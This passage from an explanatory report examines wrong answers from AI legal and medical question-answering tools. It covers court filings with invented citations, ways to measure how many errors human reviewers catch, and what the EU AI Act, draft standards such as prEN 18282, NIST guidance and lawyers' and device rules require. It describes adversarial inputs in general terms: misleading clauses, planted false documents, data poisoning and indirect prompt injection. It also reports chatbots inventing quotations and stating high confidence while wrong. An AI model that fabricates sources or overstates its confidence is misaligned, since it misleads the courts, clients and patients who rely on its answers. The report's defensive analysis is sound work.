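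In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, although he had access to legal research tools at a bar library (National Law Review, 2026). He then filed two more documents with invented cases, one of them in reply to the court's order to explain the first filing. In February 2026 the judge entered default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the opposing lawyer, who had uncovered the false citations.

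The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. The total therefore does not show how many lawyers were careless.

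These are mostly citations that generative tools invented. No attacker planted them, and a span model couldn't have produced them, but they are evidence that people skip an available check even when a lot depends on it.

The database can't give an error rate because it holds only errors that someone caught. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI and were sound, or relied on AI and had errors that went unnoticed. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), many errors that people do spot never appear in a decision, and most decisions come from state trial courts and are hard to find. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. That could mean there were fewer false citations, or that judges noticed and wrote about fewer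 of them.

The mix of errors in the database probably also reflects which ones are easy to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. A misdescribed case is much closer to a misleading span, because the source exists and looking it up by name reveals no error. Some of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than plain citation errors. One had seen legal research tools cite real cases for principles they did not contain. The true share of misdescribed cases may therefore well be higher than 26%.

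An AI system's stated confidence is an unreliable warning of errors in law too. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI systems on 60 cases on Indian contract law. Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, and its rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7%, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT.

Checking may also be getting slower. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* compared eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 drafting tasks. Newer models gave more citations per document and drew on less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify.

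### Measuring a checking step

A reviewer's approval does not reveal how many errors that reviewer would catch, and neither does a legal requirement for human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act. An organisation can find out by putting known wrong answers into the reviewer's ordinary queue, without warning, and recording the share that the reviewer stops. The trial in Pakistan used the same idea. If a share $e$ of the answers that reach the reviewer are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those, then

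$$\text{share of answers that are undetected errors} = e\,(1-d)$$

In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 80% of 30 wrong answers missed six. A reviewer who caught 45%, as *QED* readers did when they saw only the highlighted answer, would miss 16 or 17.

The measured catch rate depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of invented citations but only 30% of missing exceptions. A test with 80 invented citations and 20 missing exceptions gives a catch rate of 82%. If the system's real errors are 20% invented citations and 80% missing exceptions, the reviewer catches 43% of them. If reviewers check a span model's answers, the test should use mistakes typical of span models, such as answers that cut off an exception, clauses about another party and passages from documents that have been replaced.

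The frequency of planted errors also matters. In the experiments by González and colleagues and in *QED*, half the answers were wrong, whereas a reviewer at a law firm might see one wrong answer in fifty and read less carefully after a long run of correct ones. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin gave a similar explanation for the court filings, calling AI "just too good — but not perfect". A realistic test therefore has few planted errors and runs for a long time. Staff can know that tests take place, as long as they don't know when.

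The organisation also has to count the right answers that the reviewer rejects, just as it would count a filter's false alarms. It needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted answer that the reviewer misses before a nurse or a client acts on it.

### A trained checker with the full source

A trained reviewer with time and the whole document may catch more errors than these results suggest. The online workers judged unfamiliar subjects from one passage at most, and on screen they did better with a passage than with a single sentence. Jia and Liang's human readers mostly coped with distractors, but they were answering the question from the paragraph themselves, whereas the *QED* readers were judging an answer that someone had already highlighted.

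A reviewer could copy the first group by reading the source and settling on an answer before looking at the system's. That may not be enough, because CORA's users also answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases. But they answered from their own knowledge, and a contracts manager who has just read the 30-day clause would have better grounds for keeping that answer.

Some results for experts are encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice. The rate was higher when wrong advice contradicted them, because the 560 also include every assessment in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

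Experienced checkers catch more errors but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 19.8%, compared with roughly 80% for both groups when it was right. The percentages don't apply to checking contracts, because the task involved images and the first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust.

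The court cases also provide some evidence that human checkers can catch errors, since the opposing lawyer in *Flycatcher* and the clerk in Louisiana both found invented material once they looked for it. But an invented case is easy to expose because it is missing from the law reports. None of these studies measured how many misleading but genuine quotations trained reviewers catch when they have the full source and enough time.

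Thorough checking takes a lot of time. If a manager asks the system for the notice period in a supply contract, ruling out a better clause elsewhere means reading most of the contract, which may take as long as finding the notice period without the system. A hospital might accept that delay for questions about drug allergies, but a shop can't send every refund answer to a reviewer before the customer sees it. The customer also has little reason to check an answer that promises a refund.

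## What do AI laws and technical standards require?

A customer told that a refund is due has little reason to check the answer, and a nurse may have no time to, so much depends on the company that builds the tool. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on that company, which it calls the provider. It calls the organisation that uses the tool, such as a hospital, the deployer. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. These include some medical tools and some tools for judges, but usually not a law firm's contract search or a shop's refund assistant.

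The Act is binding, but most of the technical standards meant to spell out its duties in detail are still drafts. The guides that agencies and law firms publish are only advice.

### Risk management (Article 9)

Suppose a company sells courts a tool that answers questions about contracts, and the tool counts as high-risk. A judge asks it how long a customer had to cancel a supply contract after a price increase.

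Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with what it learns after the sale. Jia and Liang published their distractors in 2017, so a provider would struggle to argue today that a misleading clause is unforeseeable. It is equally foreseeable that a judge will act on the highlighted answer without opening the contract.

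The provider must first remove or reduce each risk through the tool's design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add safeguards against the remaining risks and give users information and, where appropriate, training. A label telling judges to check every answer therefore can't replace a feasible design change, such as showing a whole clause instead of part of it. Any risk that remains after these measures must be acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable".

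Before the sale, the provider has to test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The Act sets no figure for these thresholds, so the provider chooses them. For contract questions, it could set a limit of 2% on selective risk, or 10%. An authority could object that 10% is too high for a court, but it would have to base that objection on the tool's purpose.

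### Information for users (Article 13)

Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the tool's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect any of these. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy, but neither article prescribes a metric.

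That leaves providers a lot of freedom in choosing which accuracy figure to declare. In the earlier example, the system got 784 of its 800 answers right and declined 200 questions. Its provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 98%, counting only the answers given, or 78.4%, counting all the questions. It could also truthfully declare 93%, the share of given answers that were right when some documents contained misleading sentences.

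But a provider that advertised only the 98% would probably break the rule. Misleading text is a foreseeable circumstance that lowers accuracy, so the instructions have to mention it. This may be the Act's clearest duty to tell buyers about adversarial inputs, and it applies even if nobody has attacked the tool. The same reasoning applies to other known weaknesses, such as the fact that a span model cannot flag a false premise in the question.

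### Human oversight (Article 14)

Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the judge to understand the tool's limits, interpret its answers correctly, disregard or reverse them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

Awareness alone doesn't ensure that reviewers catch errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but errors in the advice still misled them. Article 14 doesn't expressly require evidence that reviewers catch wrong answers, though a strict authority might read the word "effectively" as requiring some. A provider that had already tested reviewers by planting known errors in their queues could provide it.

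Draft European Commission guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), say that human involvement has no effect on whether a tool is classed as high-risk, because adding a reviewer doesn't change the tool's purpose. The guidelines are advice on how to read the Act, and the Commission may still revise them.

Article 4 already requires every provider and deployer, including the shop, to take measures that support the AI literacy of its staff, whether or not its system is high-risk. Since an amendment in July 2026, the article has stated that providers and deployers need not guarantee any specific level of literacy.

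### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum score or maximum error rate. Under its second paragraph, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not have to set limits. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, an analysis by a German research institute, lists whether accuracy thresholds are suitable and whether robustness tests are thorough enough among the points that must be judged in context. It gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

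The fourth paragraph requires the system to be as resilient as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. The fifth covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning, described as manipulation of the training data, and "adversarial examples", described as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

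*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions of performance. A contract sentence that causes a tool to make a mistake could fall under either requirement, depending on how it got there. If the supplier wrote the distributor's 45-day term to regulate resale, there was no attack, and the mistake is a matter of robustness. If an outsider added the sentence to the court's copy to mislead the tool, the mistake is a matter of cybersecurity.

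In a third case, the supplier might include a genuine term partly in the hope that the customer's software will misread it. It is unclear whether the supplier counts as an unauthorised third party, because it had every right to draft the contract. A careful provider would test for such clauses as part of robustness testing anyway, since the software's wrong answer is the same either way.

Many providers build on a language model that another company supplies. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. That could matter for defences such as EXCISE, which needs access to the model's internals. Article 55 already requires the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, but this testing is meant to find large-scale dangers, so a model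 could pass without being tested on routine questions, such as one about a notice period.

### When the duties begin

Articles 9 and 13 to 15 do not apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them from 2 August 2026 without rewording them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include courts, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they come under the product safety laws in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is the late arrival of standards and of national authorities.

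Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. For a question answering tool, this exemption could last a long time. Adding ten thousand documents to the collection would change many of the tool's answers but arguably not its design. Replacing its span model with a language model would almost certainly change the design. Providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities, which would include the tool for courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

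The amendment also lets compliance with other laws satisfy parts of the Act. A product that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not its accuracy and robustness requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety laws protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15, so that it can limit overlapping duties.

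### Harmonised standards

Since the Act gives no figures, a provider might look for them in harmonised standards. These are European standards, requested by the European Commission, that turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the ones for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

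National standards bodies comment on a draft standard at the enquiry stage, before it goes to a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and a provider whose system follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the system's compliance then has to disprove it.

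Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance by other means carries the burden of proof. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only with the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its formal request to the standards bodies. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, would still have to show that its tool meets the accuracy requirements.

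So far one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. The draft in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) has clauses on verification, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after the sale and serious incidents. A company could follow all of them and still have a tool that confuses the customer with the distributor, but the standard should help the company notice, trace and correct the error. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, can't rely on it alone, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

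The other standards are at an earlier stage. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft for enquiry, covers the subject of Article 9. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* covers logging and is also a draft, as the prefix "prEN" indicates.

The committee seems to have split its work on accuracy and robustness into two parts. DIN's pages for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, both give 4 August 2026 as the start date. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body, still lists prEN 18229-2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the same draft as "Transparency".

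| Document | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft, German edition dated January 2027 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
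| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 23282 | Evaluating language systems | Draft, German edition published in September 2026 |

The standards most relevant to wrong answers, those on accuracy and robustness, are therefore the furthest behind. EN 18286 went to enquiry as a draft in October 2025 and was cited a year later. At that pace, drafts of these standards would have to go to enquiry by about December 2026 to be cited before Article 15 applies to tools for courts.

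Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in November 2026.

### What the cybersecurity draft covers

Among the draft standards, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* deals most directly with adversarial inputs. The standards bodies sell the full text, but a free preview includes the introduction, the first definitions and the clause headings.

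Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks, has a subheading for each of the five verbs in Article 15: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Of the defences described earlier, limiting who can add documents would be prevention, and a filter such as RAGuard would be detection. The draft defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack. RobustRAG would fit this definition because it limits the influence of a single passage.

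The definitions also affect which attacks a provider has to consider. An adversarial example is an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Jia and Liang's added sentence fits this definition if one sentence in a paragraph counts as small. A wholly false document doesn't fit, but the draft covers it as data poisoning, a term it extends to data that a system retrieves. The draft is more useful here than the law, because Article 15 mentions data poisoning only for training data.

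The draft uses a separate term, "indirect prompt injection", for documents that contain hidden instructions to the system. The "Liar" documents that misled GPT-5 contained false claims but no instructions, so a defence that checks only for instructions would miss them.

Undersensitivity doesn't match the definition of an adversarial example, because the system's answer stays the same when it should change. A provider that built its tests only around this definition would not look for undersensitivity.

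Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, with headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge can greatly change the result. For example, the TriShieldRAG defence stopped nearly every fixed attack but failed against most adapted ones. A test report that omitted the attacker's knowledge could include only the first result and still be accurate.

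Clause 11.9 of the draft, "Acceptance criteria", probably requires providers to set their own criteria and justify them. The heading may suggest a numerical limit, as may the draft's scope, which includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause shares a page with the start of four others, so it can hardly contain separate limits for courts, hospitals and other uses.

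The introduction supports that reading. It states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice. These positions are sensible because adaptive attackers have easily defeated published defences. They also mean that a tool could fully comply with the finished standard and still return the distributor's deadline.

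### A draft standard for evaluating language systems

ISO/IEC DIS 23282 concerns the accuracy of systems that process natural language. Europe is also considering adopting it, as prEN ISO/IEC 23282. The German edition, DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), lists a clause of about two pages on question answering in its table of contents.

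The list has no metrics under question answering. The general part covers accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and measures for generated text such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count word sequences shared with a reference text. Like F1, BLEU and ROUGE can give a high score to an answer with the wrong deadline. The draft also includes protocols for human evaluation, in which evaluators could catch a wrong deadline if they can consult the contract.

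Another clause deals with language systems made of several components. It would suit an assistant that combines search with a model.

None of the headings in the evaluation draft mention adversarial tests, robustness, abstention or calibration. One heading refers to distractors, but only as something for a language system to generate. A provider could follow the draft carefully without ever adding a misleading sentence to a test document. This gap is not a fault, because the draft is meant to measure accuracy, and the new project on robustness may fill it.

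### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two voluntary documents on similar subjects. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, last revised in 2025, classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates attacks on predictive systems, which would include span models, from attacks on generative systems, such as assistants that write their answers.

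NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can only send it queries, with grey-box attackers in between. A provider should state which kind it tested against, because attacks differ widely in the access they need. For example, AddAny requires access to the system's probabilities, while AddOneSent requires no access to the system. An attacker who plants a document in a public collection may not need access either.

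NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the contract tool, mapping would include finding out who relies on the answers, and measuring would include tests with misleading clauses. The framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, a gap it shares with Article 15. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity in the EU.

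The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, which include both span models and language models. The first part, ISO/IEC (2021), is an overview. A draft third part describes statistical methods for assessing robustness. Its one-sentence scope doesn't limit the methods to particular kinds of input, so it doesn't exclude text.

To apply such methods to text, the provider has to decide which changes should alter the correct answer and which should not. This decision is easier for photographs. A tester can randomly generate a thousand slightly darker versions of a photograph without changing the correct label, but changing one random word of a contract may change the correct answer. Testing both kinds of change would reveal whether the system keeps its answer when it should change it (overstability) and whether harmless edits alter its answer.

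Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a guide to robustness for providers who don't want to wait for the harmonised standards. The guide states that it is not legally binding. It lists prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness, but that no longer seems to be the case, so providers who rely on the guide should check for the two newer projects.

### What the provider has to decide

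*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The paper criticises the planned standards for covering all sectors without technical options for particular uses, and proposes adding layers of standards for specific uses. For a question answering tool, that would mean rules, which do not yet exist, that treat an answer about a deadline differently from a product description.

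So the provider of the court's tool has to settle the main questions alone. It must first decide what counts as a wrong answer, because if its scoring accepts a wrong deadline as correct, every threshold based on that score will also be wrong. It must then decide what error rate to accept, and whether the same rate should apply to both a cancellation deadline and the address for notices.

The provider must also choose whom to defend against. A tool that reads only documents from the court's own archive has few outside attackers, but the parties to a case wrote many of those documents and have an interest in the answer. The provider decides whether to test against a party who knows which tool the court uses.

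Defences against adversarial inputs have drawbacks. A stricter confidence threshold leaves more questions unanswered, and a filter may remove the only clause that gives the notice period. Article 15 of the Act requires appropriate levels of both accuracy and security. It also doesn't specify how much of one a provider may give up for the other.

The provider of a high-risk system has to justify these decisions in writing, because Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The provider of a refund assistant outside this class makes the same decisions, but the high-risk articles don't require it to write them down.

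## What do the rules for lawyers, medical software and customer service require?

Most law firm tools and shop refund assistants are not high-risk under the AI Act, so professional rules and consumer law matter more for them. Medical device laws govern medical software and also determine whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it. For each use, a buyer needs to know whether the tool is high-risk, who must check its answers, what evidence the rules require before use, and who pays for an error.

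### Tools for judges and tools for law firms

Point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar systems for arbitration and other alternatives to court. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes tools intended for lawyers, because lawyers act for their clients and not for the court. Under the draft, a court-appointed expert may count as acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by one side does not.

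Classification therefore depends on the intended user. If the supply contract leads to a dispute, a tool that interprets it is high-risk when the provider sells it to judges or arbitrators, but not when the provider sells it to the customer's lawyer. Yet if the tool gives the lawyer a wrong deadline, the client could lose its right to cancel before any judge is involved.

Some tools for judges are also outside the entry. Under the draft, merely retrieving information is not "researching and interpreting". For example, the draft excludes a tool that searches case evidence and gives references to its content. A tool that assigns a meaning, resolves an ambiguity or draws legal conclusions is likely to be high-risk.

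An extractive system is hard to classify under this distinction. Suppose the judge asks how long the customer had to cancel after a price increase, and the tool highlights "within 30 days". Interpretation is the better description, because the tool selected the customer's clause over the distributor's and so in effect decided which term applies. The provider could instead call this a search of the evidence, and an authority could reasonably agree. An assistant that combines several clauses and writes "The customer had 30 days" is much more clearly interpreting the contract.

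The draft treats search tools inconsistently. One paragraph generally places advanced search tools outside point 8(a). A later example places a national case-law database, which accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises decisions, inside point 8(a), then exempts it because it performs only narrow procedural tasks. The difference matters because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, still requires a provider that relies on the exemption to document its assessment before the sale and register the system.

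Providers can't avoid classification by splitting a product into modules. If a search module and an answering module together influence a judge's decision, the Commission would assess them as one system. Human review alone doesn't exempt a system either, but it can help a provider show that the software does only preparatory work.

The draft also excludes chatbots on court websites that tell visitors about procedural steps, deadlines and available remedies, because they don't assist a judge. Yet a visitor who is given the wrong appeal deadline could lose the right to appeal. This may do more harm than a judge misreading one clause, which the other side's lawyer would probably point out.

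The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It is not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect it to influence regulators. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that it may also cover general-purpose chatbots. The firm reads the draft as requiring a provider that markets a chatbot for almost any use to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its documentation. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough if the provider recommends the chatbot to courts in its advertising.

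### What a lawyer has to check

A law firm's contract tool is subject mainly to the rules of the legal profession. In the United States, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the model rules that most states use as the basis for their binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, and may not leave professional judgement to it. The underlying duty of competence covers any technology that a lawyer uses, so it also applies to a span model, which is not generative.

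Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers do not have to check everything by hand. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate.

Testing the tool on a smaller set of contracts is a sensible way to save time, but the opinion does not specify how many contracts the set should contain. The set also has to resemble the remaining contracts. Fifty standard contracts with plain cancellation clauses would show little about how the tool handles a contract that sets different deadlines for distributors and customers. If the other side drafted the contract and could gain from a misreading, the lawyer has even less reason to rely on the earlier test.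 The ABA warns about invented citations and unreliable or outdated data, but it does not discuss text that someone wrote to mislead the software.

Court rules add a separate duty for lawyers who sign filings. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. The rule applies whether the lawyer used AI, a junior colleague or a textbook. It doesn't apply to a letter telling a client the deadline for cancelling a contract, but the general duty of competence does.

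In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a case about false citations, the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. For a question about a contract, that source is the signed contract itself, including its schedules and amendments. Checking a quotation displayed by the tool is not enough, because the tool selected it.

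Neither set of rules requires a certificate or a minimum accuracy before a firm uses a tool. If a wrong answer causes a loss, the client would usually claim against the firm for negligence or breach of contract, and professional insurance may cover the claim. The firm might then try to recover the money from the software company, but licences often limit the company's liability. Courts can also punish false filings, as they did in *Flycatcher*.

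Advertising law places some limits on what sellers can claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and to have evidence for any future claim that its service performs like a professional.

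### How often legal research tools are wrong

The best-known independent test of commercial tools is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, published in 2025. In 2024, they put about 200 questions on US law to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal research companies. These products used retrieval-augmented generation over the companies' own collections. The study counted a reply as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

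Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in 17% of their replies. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database in 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and completely, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions, so a low hallucination rate does not by itself make a tool useful.

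Some questions contained a false premise. For example, one was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on guides and practice notes written by the publisher's editors, answered as if the premise were true and added another false statement. Drawing on a controlled collection does not protect a tool against misleading text from the user.

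These figures are now mainly historical because the companies have since replaced the models. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published a comparison of three newer legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who didn't use AI. On about 200 research questions, the four AI systems scored 74% to 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI systems scored about 80% and the lawyers 71%.

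That is probably real progress, but Vals AI used different questions and scoring, so comparing its 80% with Lexis+ AI's 65% would be misleading. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. The human result may understate the accuracy of a firm's advice, since lawyers often discuss difficult questions with colleagues before answering a client.

An error rate of this size puts a heavy burden on the person who checks. If 20% of a tool's answers are wrong and a firm wants no more than 1% of all answers to be undetected errors, its lawyers must catch 95% of the mistakes:

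$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.01$$

Even at the 17% rate of the better tools in 2024, lawyers would have to catch 94% of the wrong answers. The *QED* readers caught about half of the wrong answers when they saw a highlighted passage. Lawyers with the full source may do much better, but a firm that assumes a 95% catch rate without measuring it takes a considerable risk.

Neither study planted misleading documents in the collections, so their figures don't measure error rates under attack. That omission is reasonable for published case law, because outsiders can't easily add a false judgment to a commercial database. They can more easily put misleading text in contracts or an opponent's evidence, so a firm that uses the same product on uploaded documents would need another test.

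### When medical software is a device in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating patients. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, revised in 2025, excludes software that only stores data, transmits data or performs a simple search, and software that doesn't serve individual patients. Looking up library material counts as a simple search, but a search that interprets its results, for instance to identify findings in a health record, does not.

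For example, a hospital tool that finds the guideline page on amoxicillin is probably a library search. If a nurse asks "Can this patient have amoxicillin?" and the tool combines the guideline with a note about an earlier reaction, it is much more likely to be a medical device. A span model that answers general questions from the guideline, without seeing any patient's record, falls between the two. The manufacturer's description of its purpose may then determine whether it counts as a device.

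Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above, and this requirement also makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act.

The July amendment left this link in place. It moved industrial machinery to a separate regime but not medical devices, although the device industry had lobbied for one, as MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, explains in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that one integrated assessment covers both laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to these devices from August 2028.

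This arrangement could change under a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Until lawmakers adopt such a change, manufacturers have to plan for both laws.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI components that are used only for convenience or user assistance and have no bearing on safety. An assistant in an infusion pump that explains how to change the display language would therefore not count, but one that answers questions about alarm limits still could, because a wrong answer might endanger a patient.

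### The four American criteria

A US statute excludes clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January. The guidance is final but does not bind companies or courts.

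The software is exempt only if it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces or continuous glucose readings. A tool that processes only written guidelines and notes meets this criterion. The software may use a single blood glucose result, which counts as medical information, but not a stream of sensor readings, which counts as a pattern.

The software must work with medical information, such as patient records, clinical guidelines, published studies and approved drug labels. For general sources, the FDA expects information that someone has independently verified as accurate, reliable and "not omitting material information". This standard excludes much of the open web, including "Liar" documents of the kind that misled GPT-5, so a tool that searches unverified websites would have difficulty claiming the exemption.

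The output must support a health care professional's decision without replacing it. Nurses count as professionals but patients don't, so recommendation software for patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. Lists of treatment options and warnings about drug allergies can qualify. A tool that gives a single answer, as a span model does, meets the statute's terms less easily because the FDA treats a specific treatment output as a directive. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider.

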